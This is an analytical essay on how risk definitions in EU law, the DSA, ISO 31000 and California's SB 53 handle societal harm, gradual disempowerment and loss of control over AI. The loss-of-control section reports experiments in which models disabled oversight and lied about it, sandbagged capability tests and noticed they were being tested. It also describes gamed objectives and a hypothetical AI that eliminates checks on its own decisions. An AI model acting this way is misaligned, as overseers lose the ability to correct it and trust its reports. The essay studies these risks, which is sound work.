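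The hardest limit to overcome is that somebody usually has to complain. Only 20 of the 400 wrongly stopped shoppers complain, and people who never notice the cameras have no reason to. Two of the asylum authorities in FRA's study did not tell applicants that officials used AI to search for information about their home countries, so applicants could not challenge the use of AI itself on appeal.

The law can sometimes be enforced without a complaint from a victim. In 2008, in a case brought by a Belgian equality body, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an employer discriminates by publicly announcing that it will not recruit people of a certain ethnic origin, even if no rejected applicant comes forward. The AI Act lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to the market surveillance authority, whether or not the breach affected them. Under Article 77, as amended in 2026, public bodies that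 enforce fundamental rights can obtain documents through that authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer if necessary.

An equality body could therefore examine the supplier's error rates without waiting for a shopper to sue. But its power covers only documents created or kept under the Act. The chain probably has no duty to carry out an Article 27 assessment, so the equality body would find no assessment explaining why the chain thought it needed to scan a million faces.

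## Harm to society as a whole

An equality body can look for discrimination without waiting for a victim to sue, but discrimination still has individual victims. AI can also damage things that people share, such as elections or the courts, without giving any one person a complaint worth bringing. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) argues that EU law deals badly with this damage because it relies heavily on individuals to defend their own rights.

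### Individual, collective and societal harm

Smuha, a legal scholar, defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, including the breach of a right. An individual harm sets back the interests of one identifiable person. A collective harm is the sum of similar harms to the members of a group, who may be strangers. A societal harm sets back an interest of society at large, which goes beyond the sum of individual interests.

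Her first example is a biased face-recognition system, which fits the shop chain's case. Each wrongly stopped shopper suffers an individual harm, and the 240 wrong stops of minority shoppers add up to a collective one. People, including those who have never entered the shop, also have an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally whatever their skin colour.

In the second example, a campaign uses personal data to work out which messages will sway which voters. Some voters agreed to share their data and may not mind, but the election result affects everyone. In the third example, officials use AI to help decide on welfare benefits or tax fraud. If they cannot judge whether its output is lawful, or have too many cases to check, nobody is really accountable for the decision. People who never apply for a benefit still have an interest in officials obeying the law.

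Smuha gives three reasons why individuals seldom challenge such practices. They may not know that AI harmed them, or be unable to prove it (the "knowledge gap problem"). Their loss may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit (the "threshold problem"). Or they may have consented in return for a personal benefit, without considering anyone else (the "egocentrism problem"). The damage also tends to appear late and come from many organisations at once, so it is hard to say who caused it.

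Smuha argues that an interest in living among equals differs from an interest in not suffering discrimination oneself. This responds to the objection that only individuals have interests, so a societal harm is just a very small harm to everybody. Smuha's claim seems right, but it does not show that society has interests apart from its members. Distinguishing societal from individual harm is still useful, because damage to a shared institution differs from many small losses added together.

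### Sums of small harms and damage to institutions

When 50 chains use the same software, guards wrongly stop 20,000 people a year, who lose $30 million in total. Halving the errors would halve the loss, and paying each person $1,500 would repair much of it. Harm to shared institutions doesn't shrink in proportion to the errors, and compensating individuals doesn't repair much of it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign sends misleading AI-written messages to 2,000,000 voters, and one in 200 switches from candidate A to candidate B. The 10,000 switched votes move the margin by 20,000, so B wins by 5,000 instead of losing by 15,000. If the campaign had reached half as many people, B would still have lost. None of the 10,000 voters changed the result alone, and compensating them would not give the country the government it would otherwise have chosen. The smaller campaign might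 also do damage if people who heard about it stopped trusting elections.

Economists have studied how one bank's failure can bring down other banks that were sound. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) draws on finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems to identify four features of systemic risk: large scale, harm that exceeds the sum of individual losses, possible irreversibility, and connections that let a failure spread unpredictably. AI could create systemic risk when, for example, many employers rely on one biased model or several models trained on similar data fail together.

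Effects on institutions are difficult to measure because there is rarely a second society for comparison, but science is one of the easier cases because it leaves a written record. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They used a language model to identify research that used AI, and checked its choices against experts' labels. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics across science as a whole and 22% less engagement between scientists.

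The study can't establish whether AI caused all of this, because ambitious scientists may adopt new tools sooner. A narrower range of topics also isn't necessarily bad, if the remaining topics are the more fruitful ones. The result is relevant here because the scientists who use AI benefit from it. A laboratory that listed risks to its own objectives would have no reason to include a loss of variety in science, and no scientist would have grounds to complain.

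### The AI Act's systemic risk

The AI Act has a separate category for large-scale risk, called systemic risk. Article 3(65) limits it to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to the products built on the models.

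"High-impact capabilities" match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission can also designate other models. Providers of all these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and an official code of practice describes how.

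The definition mentions society but covers few of the cases in Smuha's article. Face-recognition software isn't a general-purpose model, and a campaign can write misleading messages with a fairly modest general-purpose model. Hacker and colleagues conclude that a risk probably counts as "specific" only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. On this reading, a fraud risk would qualify if a fraudster's chance of success rose from 1% with older models to 5% with the newest, but not if it rose from 20% to 21%, although the danger is much greater in the second case. A model can also stop being one of the most advanced when better ones appear, even if people use it as before.

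Hacker and colleagues also criticise the reference to the market in the Act's definition of systemic risk, since large-scale discrimination or false information may do grave damage with little effect on trade. They would read "market" broadly, to include the rights on which EU law bases it. They accept that there are good reasons to place the heaviest duties on a few large providers, such as sparing small companies and concentrating enforcement where danger is most likely. But they want the Act to state those reasons as limits on who must act, because writing them into the definition implies that smaller models cannot cause systemic risk.

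The Act's high-risk rules fill part of the gap. They cover AI that helps judges interpret the law and AI meant to influence how people vote. But under Article 9, the provider looks for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so damage to an election counts only to the extent that it affects one of these.

### The duty on very large platforms

The Digital Services Act comes closer to Smuha's idea. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these companies must assess systemic risks from the design, functioning and use of their services. The risks fall into four groups: illegal content; effects on fundamental rights; effects on civic discourse, elections and public security; and effects on public health, minors, gender-based violence and people's well-being. The companies must consider how their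 recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, contribute to these risks. These duties apply even if nobody has shown an effect on the market or an injury to a particular person.

ISO/IEC 42001's guidance suggests an even wider range of societal impacts, including jobs, taxes, culture and the natural environment, but it is only advice.

The weak point of Article 34 is that each platform assesses itself. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), a review by two civil society organisations, examined the reports that Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, LinkedIn, TikTok and X published in late 2025. The companies mostly blamed "bad actors", such as foreign governments spreading disinformation, and rarely asked whether ranking posts by engagement harms public debate. They listed many protective measures but left out the baseline figures and outcomes an outsider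 would need to judge whether the measures work. Liberties and EPD campaign for stronger rules, and their ratings are matters of judgement, but readers can easily check that the figures are missing. American technology companies similarly tell their investors that societal risk comes from what other people do with their products.

DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reviewed elections in Romania, Germany and Poland in 2024 and 2025 and called the picture "sobering". There can also be a gap between the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act. A recital of the AI Act presumes that providers of general-purpose models built into very large platforms meet their systemic-risk duties if they manage risk under the DSA, unless significant further risks emerge. That presumption depends on the quality of the platform's risk assessment, and X's published reports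 never assessed Grok.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Elections and courts are at least institutions that somebody is watching. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a wider loss that could come about although nobody intends it and no AI system tries to seize power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people's work.
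2. Organisations replace people with AI when this serves their objectives, and those that refuse fall behind their rivals.
3. Institutions therefore come to depend less on people.
4. An institution that does not need people has less reason to serve them, and people have less power to make it do so.
5. Losses in one area weaken the protections in others.
6. People could therefore become unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps permanently.

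The first premise depends on the influence people have because companies and governments need them. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output and that about 60% had long gone to pay for work. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

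The main evidence for the fourth premise comes from states that live on oil revenue. They need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them, although political scientists dispute how much of this the oil explains. The fifth premise rules out some obvious remedies. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then rely for that income on a government that no longer depended on their taxes.

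The process can begin before companies dismiss everyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people may first face competition from teams of humans and AI. If teams that leave their judgement to the AI are more efficient, they could win even though their work reflects human values less well.

No organisation has to record a risk along the way. The examples in this table are invented:

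| Organisation and objective | Decision | Risks it would record | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer: settle claims cheaply | AI replaces claims staff | Software failures, fines | Wages and the power to strike |
| Broadcaster: keep its audience | AI writes most programmes | Copyright claims, falling ratings | Part of their influence on culture |
| Tax authority: collect what is due | AI decides most cases | Wrong demands, appeals | Officials who can use discretion |
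| Army: deter attack | Autonomous weapons replace soldiers | Malfunctions, hacking | Soldiers who can refuse an order |

Each list could be complete under ISO 31000. Defining risk as harm would not help much, because none of these decisions has to injure anyone, and an insurer with one in 10,000 of the country's workers could truthfully call its share of the problem tiny. Rights are also an uncertain defence. People might keep their votes and their courts, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that formal authority can outlast effective influence.

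### Objections and replies

One objection is that people would still own the machines. The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own capital, and that governments could tax any wages AI did earn. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which was rich at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership also lasts only as long as a state enforces it. But the aristocracy lost power to other people, so the example better fits the essay's conclusion that power would become concentrated among a few people.

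The essay also gives reasons to doubt that the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would let themselves lose control. They could ask truthful AI for warnings, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. A defender could answer that leaders can keep their office after losing its power, as in Britain, where the government still acts in the king's name. But British kings did not lose their power unnoticed, since Parliament fought one of them in a civil war and had him executed.

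Handing decisions to AI might even be good for people if the AI is competent and its goals match theirs. According to the essay, refusing could be "a grave mistake." But the AI might follow someone else's wishes. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the drift can happen even when every system does exactly what its operator asked. The insurer's AI would pursue the insurer's objectives, which already leave out the public.

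Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument treats society as passive. Its feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas in practice people who feel threatened organise, strike and vote, and may reverse a trend. The objection is persuasive for the early stages, when employers and governments still need people, but less so later. Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes to lose force once AI can do the work, and protest to lose force once AI can predict and suppress it. For the same reason, waiting until people understand a slow problem better, as the essay suggests, is safe only if they keep the means to respond.

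The weaker conclusion, that most people could lose much of their influence without anyone planning it, is better supported than the claim that all of humanity would. The essay's author accepts that markets and culture could disempower most people while an elite lets it happen. The author guesses that everyone losing power while AI follows instructions is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The weaker conclusion is enough to show that an organisation's own risk register can miss harm to society.

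### Whose objectives could stand for society's?

Public bodies can use ISO 31000 too. A legislature or regulator could adopt objectives for society, such as fair elections or a limit on false accusations, and treat anything that might affect those objectives as a risk. Harms that the shop chain can ignore would then count as risks for a public body with the power to act on them.

Suppose a regulator decides that the 50 chains together may wrongly stop no more than 5,000 people a year and divides that limit equally. Each chain then has a limit of 100, the objective Chain B chose for itself in the earlier comparison, and Chain A would have to adopt it too. The regulator would also count benefits, such as less theft.

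Financial supervision already works somewhat like this. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU set up a board to watch for disruption to the financial system as a whole, regardless of individual banks' objectives. For AI, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions, and how well people can still understand legislation. A government could set targets for such measures and manage the risk of missing them.

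An objective-relative definition can therefore cover harm to society, provided that someone holds the right objectives and can impose them on others. The hard part is deciding who that should be. There may not even be a consistent answer to what society wants, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Imagine three equal groups of voters who rank what a regulator should protect first:

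| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Privacy | Safety | Low prices |
| 2 | Safety | Low prices | Privacy |
| 3 | Low prices | Privacy | Safety |

Two of three groups prefer privacy to safety, two prefer safety to low prices, and two prefer low prices to privacy. Whichever objective the regulator puts first, two of the groups would prefer a different one.

Legislatures have the best claim to choose the objectives, because voters can remove their members. But children, foreigners and people not yet born have no vote, and a majority may care little about a minority that suffers most of the errors. A new government can also drop an objective, much as the White House wanted climate change and misinformation taken out of NIST's framework. And if AI distorts elections or makes the state less dependent on its citizens, it damages the legislature that is supposed to notice such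 harm.

Regulators have more expertise and a weaker mandate. Hacker and colleagues report a concern among legal scholars that the two EU laws on AI and platforms leave officials to decide what a term like "civic discourse" requires, whereas financial supervisors work with fairly explicit goals and indicators. Standards committees have the weakest mandate, since no voter chose their members. They are well placed to decide how to measure wrong stops, but have no particular authority to decide how many are acceptable.

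Smuha's proposals do not rely on any one of these bodies to speak for everyone. Under EU environmental law, members of the public can obtain information that authorities hold, comment on projects before approval and challenge unlawful decisions, without showing that they have suffered harm themselves. Smuha would extend these rights to AI, publish impact assessments for comment, and have an independent agency monitor AI's effects on society. In 2021 she criticised the draft AI Act for not even letting citizens complain to an authority. The final Act lets them complain but gives them no general right to take part in decisions about AI. Her proposals start with AI that public authorities use, and extend to private companies only where their systems significantly affect society. A shopper who wanted to object to the cameras before the grocery chain installed them would therefore first have to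 show that they would affect society significantly.

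## Loss of control over AI systems

Loss of control over AI usually means that systems stop doing what anyone asked and nobody can easily correct them. Such an event could hurt everybody. The argument that objective-relative definitions of risk leave out third parties is harder to make here, because the company that built the system also has a great deal to lose. Institutions could also gradually stop serving people even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

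### Two definitions

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The scenarios vary in severity, and some experts think the worst could end in human extinction.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can sign to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk, defines loss of control more broadly than the International AI Safety Report does. According to the copy in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, loss of control means humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Suppose a model ignores its developer's stop command for an hour, until an engineer cuts the power. The developer could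 not reliably shut the model down, so the event fits the code's definition. It does not fit the International AI Safety Report's definition, because the engineer could easily regain control by cutting the power.

A broad definition suits a company that wants to prevent disasters, because it needs to notice small failures early. The narrow definition is more useful to emergency planners, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts it because it singles out catastrophes. The paper bases its plans on whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible", which is sensible because a response team can still aim to regain control in the first case.

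Bengio and colleagues concentrate on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them. They distinguish it from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control fades, much as in gradual disempowerment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both, and adds that humans might deliberately release highly autonomous systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can make humans lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if thousands of trading and payment agents interfered with one another until the banking system stopped working, neither humans nor AI would control it.

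### Evidence and disagreement

Bengio and colleagues think an active loss of control requires AI systems to have, at the same time, the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or permission to move money. Experts disagree about all three conditions. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

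Laboratory experiments have produced some of the behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. When told to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Others scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models also regularly detect that they are being tested. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will behave as well in use as it does in testing.

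These experiments are good evidence that models sometimes act against their operators' wishes and misreport what they did. They are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the situations to elicit this behavior. They also don't show that a system could keep people from regaining control, which would require it to use several abilities together over a long period while people tried to stop it.

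In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing AI systems could not cause a loss of control. But they reported that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so judgements about what agents cannot do go out of date quickly. The Singapore document, from August, found that current systems use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. It recommends tracking warning signs such as resistance to shutdown and self-replication.

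An irreversible loss of control can happen only once, so past frequency is no guide to its likelihood, though smaller incidents may give some warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades loss of control by severity, up to a fifth level at which corrective measures no longer work, and predicts that it will emerge gradually. If that is right, it matters a great deal whether organisations' definitions of risk give them a reason to record incidents at the lower levels.

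### Why a deployer's objectives might not cover it

Critics of objective-relative risk can make a bold claim here, that no deployer's objectives cover loss of control at all.

Definitions of risk based on a deployer's objectives can miss loss of control partly because a model can become dangerous before any outside organization deploys it. This can happen while the developer is still training the model, or while the developer's staff use it to write software and run experiments. During training there is no deployer whose objectives could count, and during internal use the only deployer is the developer. Even a thorough risk register at a grocery chain, for example, cannot include a model that nobody has yet offered to sell to the chain.

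Another reason is that a company can lose no more than it is worth, as with the developer that could cause $1 trillion of damage but lose only $10 billion. AI agents can also disregard harm beyond their own losses. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses agents whose losses end when their task does, although the person they work for still bears whatever follows. In one of its examples, an AI assistant estimates that a dissatisfied user will end the conversation. The assistant's reward doesn't cover anything after that, so it has no reason to avoid a disruptive answer that harms the user later. A company with limited losses could be running such an agent, and neither would then have a reason to count the damage that continues after its own losses end.

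The critics' remaining reason is that a system can hit its measured target while doing the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, so going to the coin and going to that place looked identical. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly, and a deployer whose objective was a high approval rating would have recorded this as a success.

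### The objection that everyone loses

An obvious objection is that losing control of AI would defeat every organisation's objectives. A bank cannot lend and a hospital cannot treat patients if AI systems that nobody controls have taken over the power grid. On this view, any competent risk manager would have to list the danger, so ISO 31000 would cover it without a definition based on harm or rights.

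An organisation's objectives can cover loss of control over AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses hazards from the viewpoint of AI developers and their executives. The losses it lists as unacceptable to them include losing human control over the company's internal infrastructure or code. This appears as a loss to the company, alongside lost intellectual property, reputation, revenue and legal standing.

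But a risk can be listed in a risk register without getting the weight it deserves. Suppose a developer considers all outcomes in which it ceases to exist equally bad, and is choosing between a careful strategy and a fast one. The figures are invented, and the two ways of failing cannot both happen.

| Strategy | Chance of bankruptcy | Chance of losing control of its AI | Chance that the company ceases to exist |
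|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20% | 1% | 21% |
| Fast | 10% | 5% | 15% |

The fast strategy is safer for the company, although it makes a loss of control five times as likely. For everyone else, the bankruptcy of one developer is a minor event, so the second column of figures is the one that matters to them. The developer lists loss of control in its risk register under both strategies, but the worst outcome on its scale is the end of the company.

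Defenders of objective-relative definitions can point out that executives and shareholders also have lives and families to lose. A developer can also make avoiding a global catastrophe one of its objectives, and under ISO 31000 it would then have to treat the rise from 1% to 5% as a grave risk. Some developers may do this sincerely, but it is less clear whether they can keep to it, because Bengio and colleagues expect companies to face pressure to cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop. An executive may also reason that a rival would run the same risk anyway, as a software supplier might excuse its errors by pointing to a competitor's.

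The gap is wider still for organisations that only use AI. A grocery chain could accurately list loss of control as a risk that would ruin it, as it might list nuclear war. But it would spend no money on the risk, because it can do nothing about it.

### What optimisation does to the things an objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a system will drive down the things its objective does not mention rather than leave them alone.

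Their model describes the state of the world, *s*, by *L* attributes that people value. People's utility *U*(*s*) rises with each attribute, but the AI's objective rises with only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*. A constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 limits which states are possible. *C* also rises with each attribute, so once the world reaches that limit, increasing one attribute means decreasing another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The AI keeps improving its score on its objective as far as it can, and nobody ever changes that objective.

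If the AI settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, so it would not have settled.

In a hypothetical example, a bank has an AI that divides ten hours of staff time a day between processing loans and checking the AI's own decisions. People value both activities, and the value of each is the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less. The AI's objective counts only the loans.

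| Hours on loans | Hours on checking | AI's score | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At first the AI makes everyone better off, since the bank was spending too much time on checking. Past the halfway point its score keeps rising while the total value falls, and by the end nobody checks its decisions. The AI reduces checking only because staff hours are limited and every hour spent on checking is an hour it could use for loans.

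In the bank example, the damage stops when checking reaches zero hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved a stronger result, in which people's utility eventually falls below any given level. This requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, and that pushing the world very far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns of a suitable kind ensure the second condition. Their own example is a system that recommends online content and counts advertising revenue and the quality of users' engagement, but not the diversity of content or the well-being of the community. Total value rises for a while and then drops, whichever two of the four attributes the system optimises.

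The result depends on its assumptions, and the paper examines what happens without some of them. If the AI has to leave omitted attributes as it found them, gains in its score are real gains. At the bank, it would have to hold checking at nine hours, and the total could not fall below 4.00. But a real system would need to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has written down.

People can also revise the objective as they go. A manager who reviewed the bank's figures every evening could add checking to the objective once the split reached five and five. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can keep making people better off, provided that the AI does not waste resources, changes the world slowly relative to how often people review the objective, and always works on what people currently care about most. The AI must also not interfere with people's ability to revise its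 objective, so this remedy is no longer available once they have lost control. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the result among works on another precaution, limiting how powerfully a system can pursue its objective.

The theorem applies to companies only by analogy, with the risk register as the incomplete objective. The analogy has some basis, since *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's incomplete objective with contracts between people, which usually leave things out too. But people fill the gaps in a contract with help from outside structures such as law and custom. Companies also have employees with consciences and do not pursue any goal without limit, and legislatures change what companies have to aim for.

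Still, the analogy suggests that an omitted harm may grow as well as go unrecorded. The shop chain's only objective is to cut theft cheaply, and a guard who is double-checking an alert is not stopping thieves. The chain therefore always has a reason to reduce double-checking, and guards would then stop more innocent people.

### How harm-centred and rights-based approaches cope

A harm-based definition of risk includes loss of control without any argument about objectives, but applying it requires a probability, and nobody has a good one. If an event would kill all 8 billion people alive, a probability of 1 in 10 means 800 million expected deaths, and a probability of 1 in 10 million means 800. Serious people's estimates differ by about that much. An analyst who writes "unlikely, very severe" in a risk grid avoids choosing between these figures.

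Better methods may narrow the range, but they are at an early stage. Touzet and colleagues found that developers' public estimates of risk are mostly measurements of what a model can do. These measurements can inform an estimate of risk, but they leave out how an ability would lead to harm and how likely each step is. Published scenarios tend to cover a single field, such as cyberattacks, and usually end before the final harm. Bengio and colleagues likewise list detailed threat models and estimates of uncertainty among the main gaps in the evidence.

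Article 9 of the AI Act starts its risk analysis from a high-risk system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. It covers a loss of control that happens while every user follows the instructions, but only if that risk is known or reasonably foreseeable, and experts disagree about whether it is. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose from which to start the analysis.

Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries each combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. They would like the same for AI, but developers do not yet understand their models' inner workings well enough to give such guarantees. Touzet and colleagues therefore recommend research into provably safe AI systems.

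Even with a reliable probability, someone would have to decide whether it was low enough. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, call this arguably the hardest step for general-purpose AI, because it combines technical and moral judgement. They think a provider's engineers or managers should not make the moral judgement alone, and should find out what society as a whole considers acceptable. In older industries an engineer can often look up the answer in a standard that the legislator has approved, but there is no such standard for the newest AI.

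Under a rights-based framing, people can object to a company risking other people's lives without knowing the exact probability of harm. The weakness of this framing is that courts usually want an identifiable victim. Before a loss of control, nobody can claim to be affected more than anyone else, because everyone on Earth faces the same disputed danger. If the loss of control is irreversible, a court might not be able to enforce its judgment afterward.

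Climate change raises a similar problem, and courts have partly solved it. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated human rights by doing too little about climate change. The court did not accept the four women who complained as victims, but it allowed their association to bring the case. An association could conceivably try the same over AI, but it would have a harder task, because the judges in the Swiss case could rely on decades of measurements and the defendant was a state with a duty to protect its residents.

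### Rules that name loss of control

Lawmakers can avoid some of these problems by naming loss of control directly, so that companies must consider it whatever their objectives are. The EU code of practice and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, both do this. The details of SB 53 come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law.

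| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Binding |
| Who has to act | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Minimum harm | None in the definition of loss of control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
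| Who sets the acceptable level of risk | The provider, which must justify its criteria | The developer, which must publish its approach |
| Internal use | Needs the same decision that the risk is acceptable | Developer sends summaries of its assessments to a state office |

#### The EU code

Signatories of the code must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They write scenarios for each risk, test the model and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", so the lack of numerical probabilities is less of an obstacle. The code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess.

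The provider may develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, so the rule applies before any outside deployer exists. The security rules treat AI models as possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees, and call for barriers to stop a model from copying itself out of the company.

However, the provider chooses its own criteria. For loss of control, it must define measurable levels of ability, at least one of which its model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. Suppose one provider sets its next threshold at a model that copies itself successfully in 5% of tests, and another sets it at 50%. A model that succeeds in 20% of tests has passed the first threshold but not the second. Both providers must explain their choice to the EU's AI Office, and in most cases bring in independent evaluators, so the second would need to justify its higher threshold.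 But the code does not specify what the threshold should be. The provider must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead, but they may have no influence.

The people who led the drafting of this part of the code assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The duties fall on companies that can do something about the danger, so a grocery chain does not need to be covered. A standard written for every kind of organisation cannot target duties in this way.

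#### California's SB 53

SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to harm above the thresholds in the table. One way this can happen is loss of control, which the law describes as a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The definition gives no special weight to shareholders' losses, and serious injuries to 51 people with no connection to the developer would exceed the threshold.

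Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks. The framework must cover internal use, which widens the developers' obligations, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* points out. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

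The public does not see these summaries, because the law exempts them from the state's public records rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues more broadly that transparency alone is not enough. The law holds developers to their own commitments but does not set a maximum level of risk. However, a developer that publishes a weak framework invites criticism, and one that publishes a strong framework and ignores it can face a civil penalty. Secrecy also has a purpose when a summary describes exploitable security weaknesses.

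The thresholds apply to single incidents, so they can exclude harm that is spread across many. If a hundred incidents each seriously injured 40 people, 4,000 people would be hurt, but no incident would reach the threshold. The kind of gradual loss of control that the Institute for Security and Technology expects might never cause an incident that reaches it.

SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring developers to report some events in which nobody has been hurt. Developers must report within 15 days if a model deceived them to get around their controls, provided this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. They have 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can report incidents too. In the US Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have introduced a federal bill,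 the AI Risk Evaluation Act, that includes duties to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems.

#### A smaller incident under both sets of rules

Most failures of control will be far smaller than the scenarios these rules were written for, and their victims may never have used the system. Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent internally, and the agent breaks into a public health service's database and copies the records of 100,000 patients. Nobody is injured, and the clean-up costs $20 million.

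The damage is a fiftieth of SB 53's financial threshold, so the developer would probably not have to report anything to California unless the agent also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. A signatory of the EU code would probably have to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, and name the victims or the affected group. Under both sets of rules, the reports go to public authorities, so the patients would have to rely on other laws, such as data protection laws, to find out that a system they had never heard of had copied their medical records.
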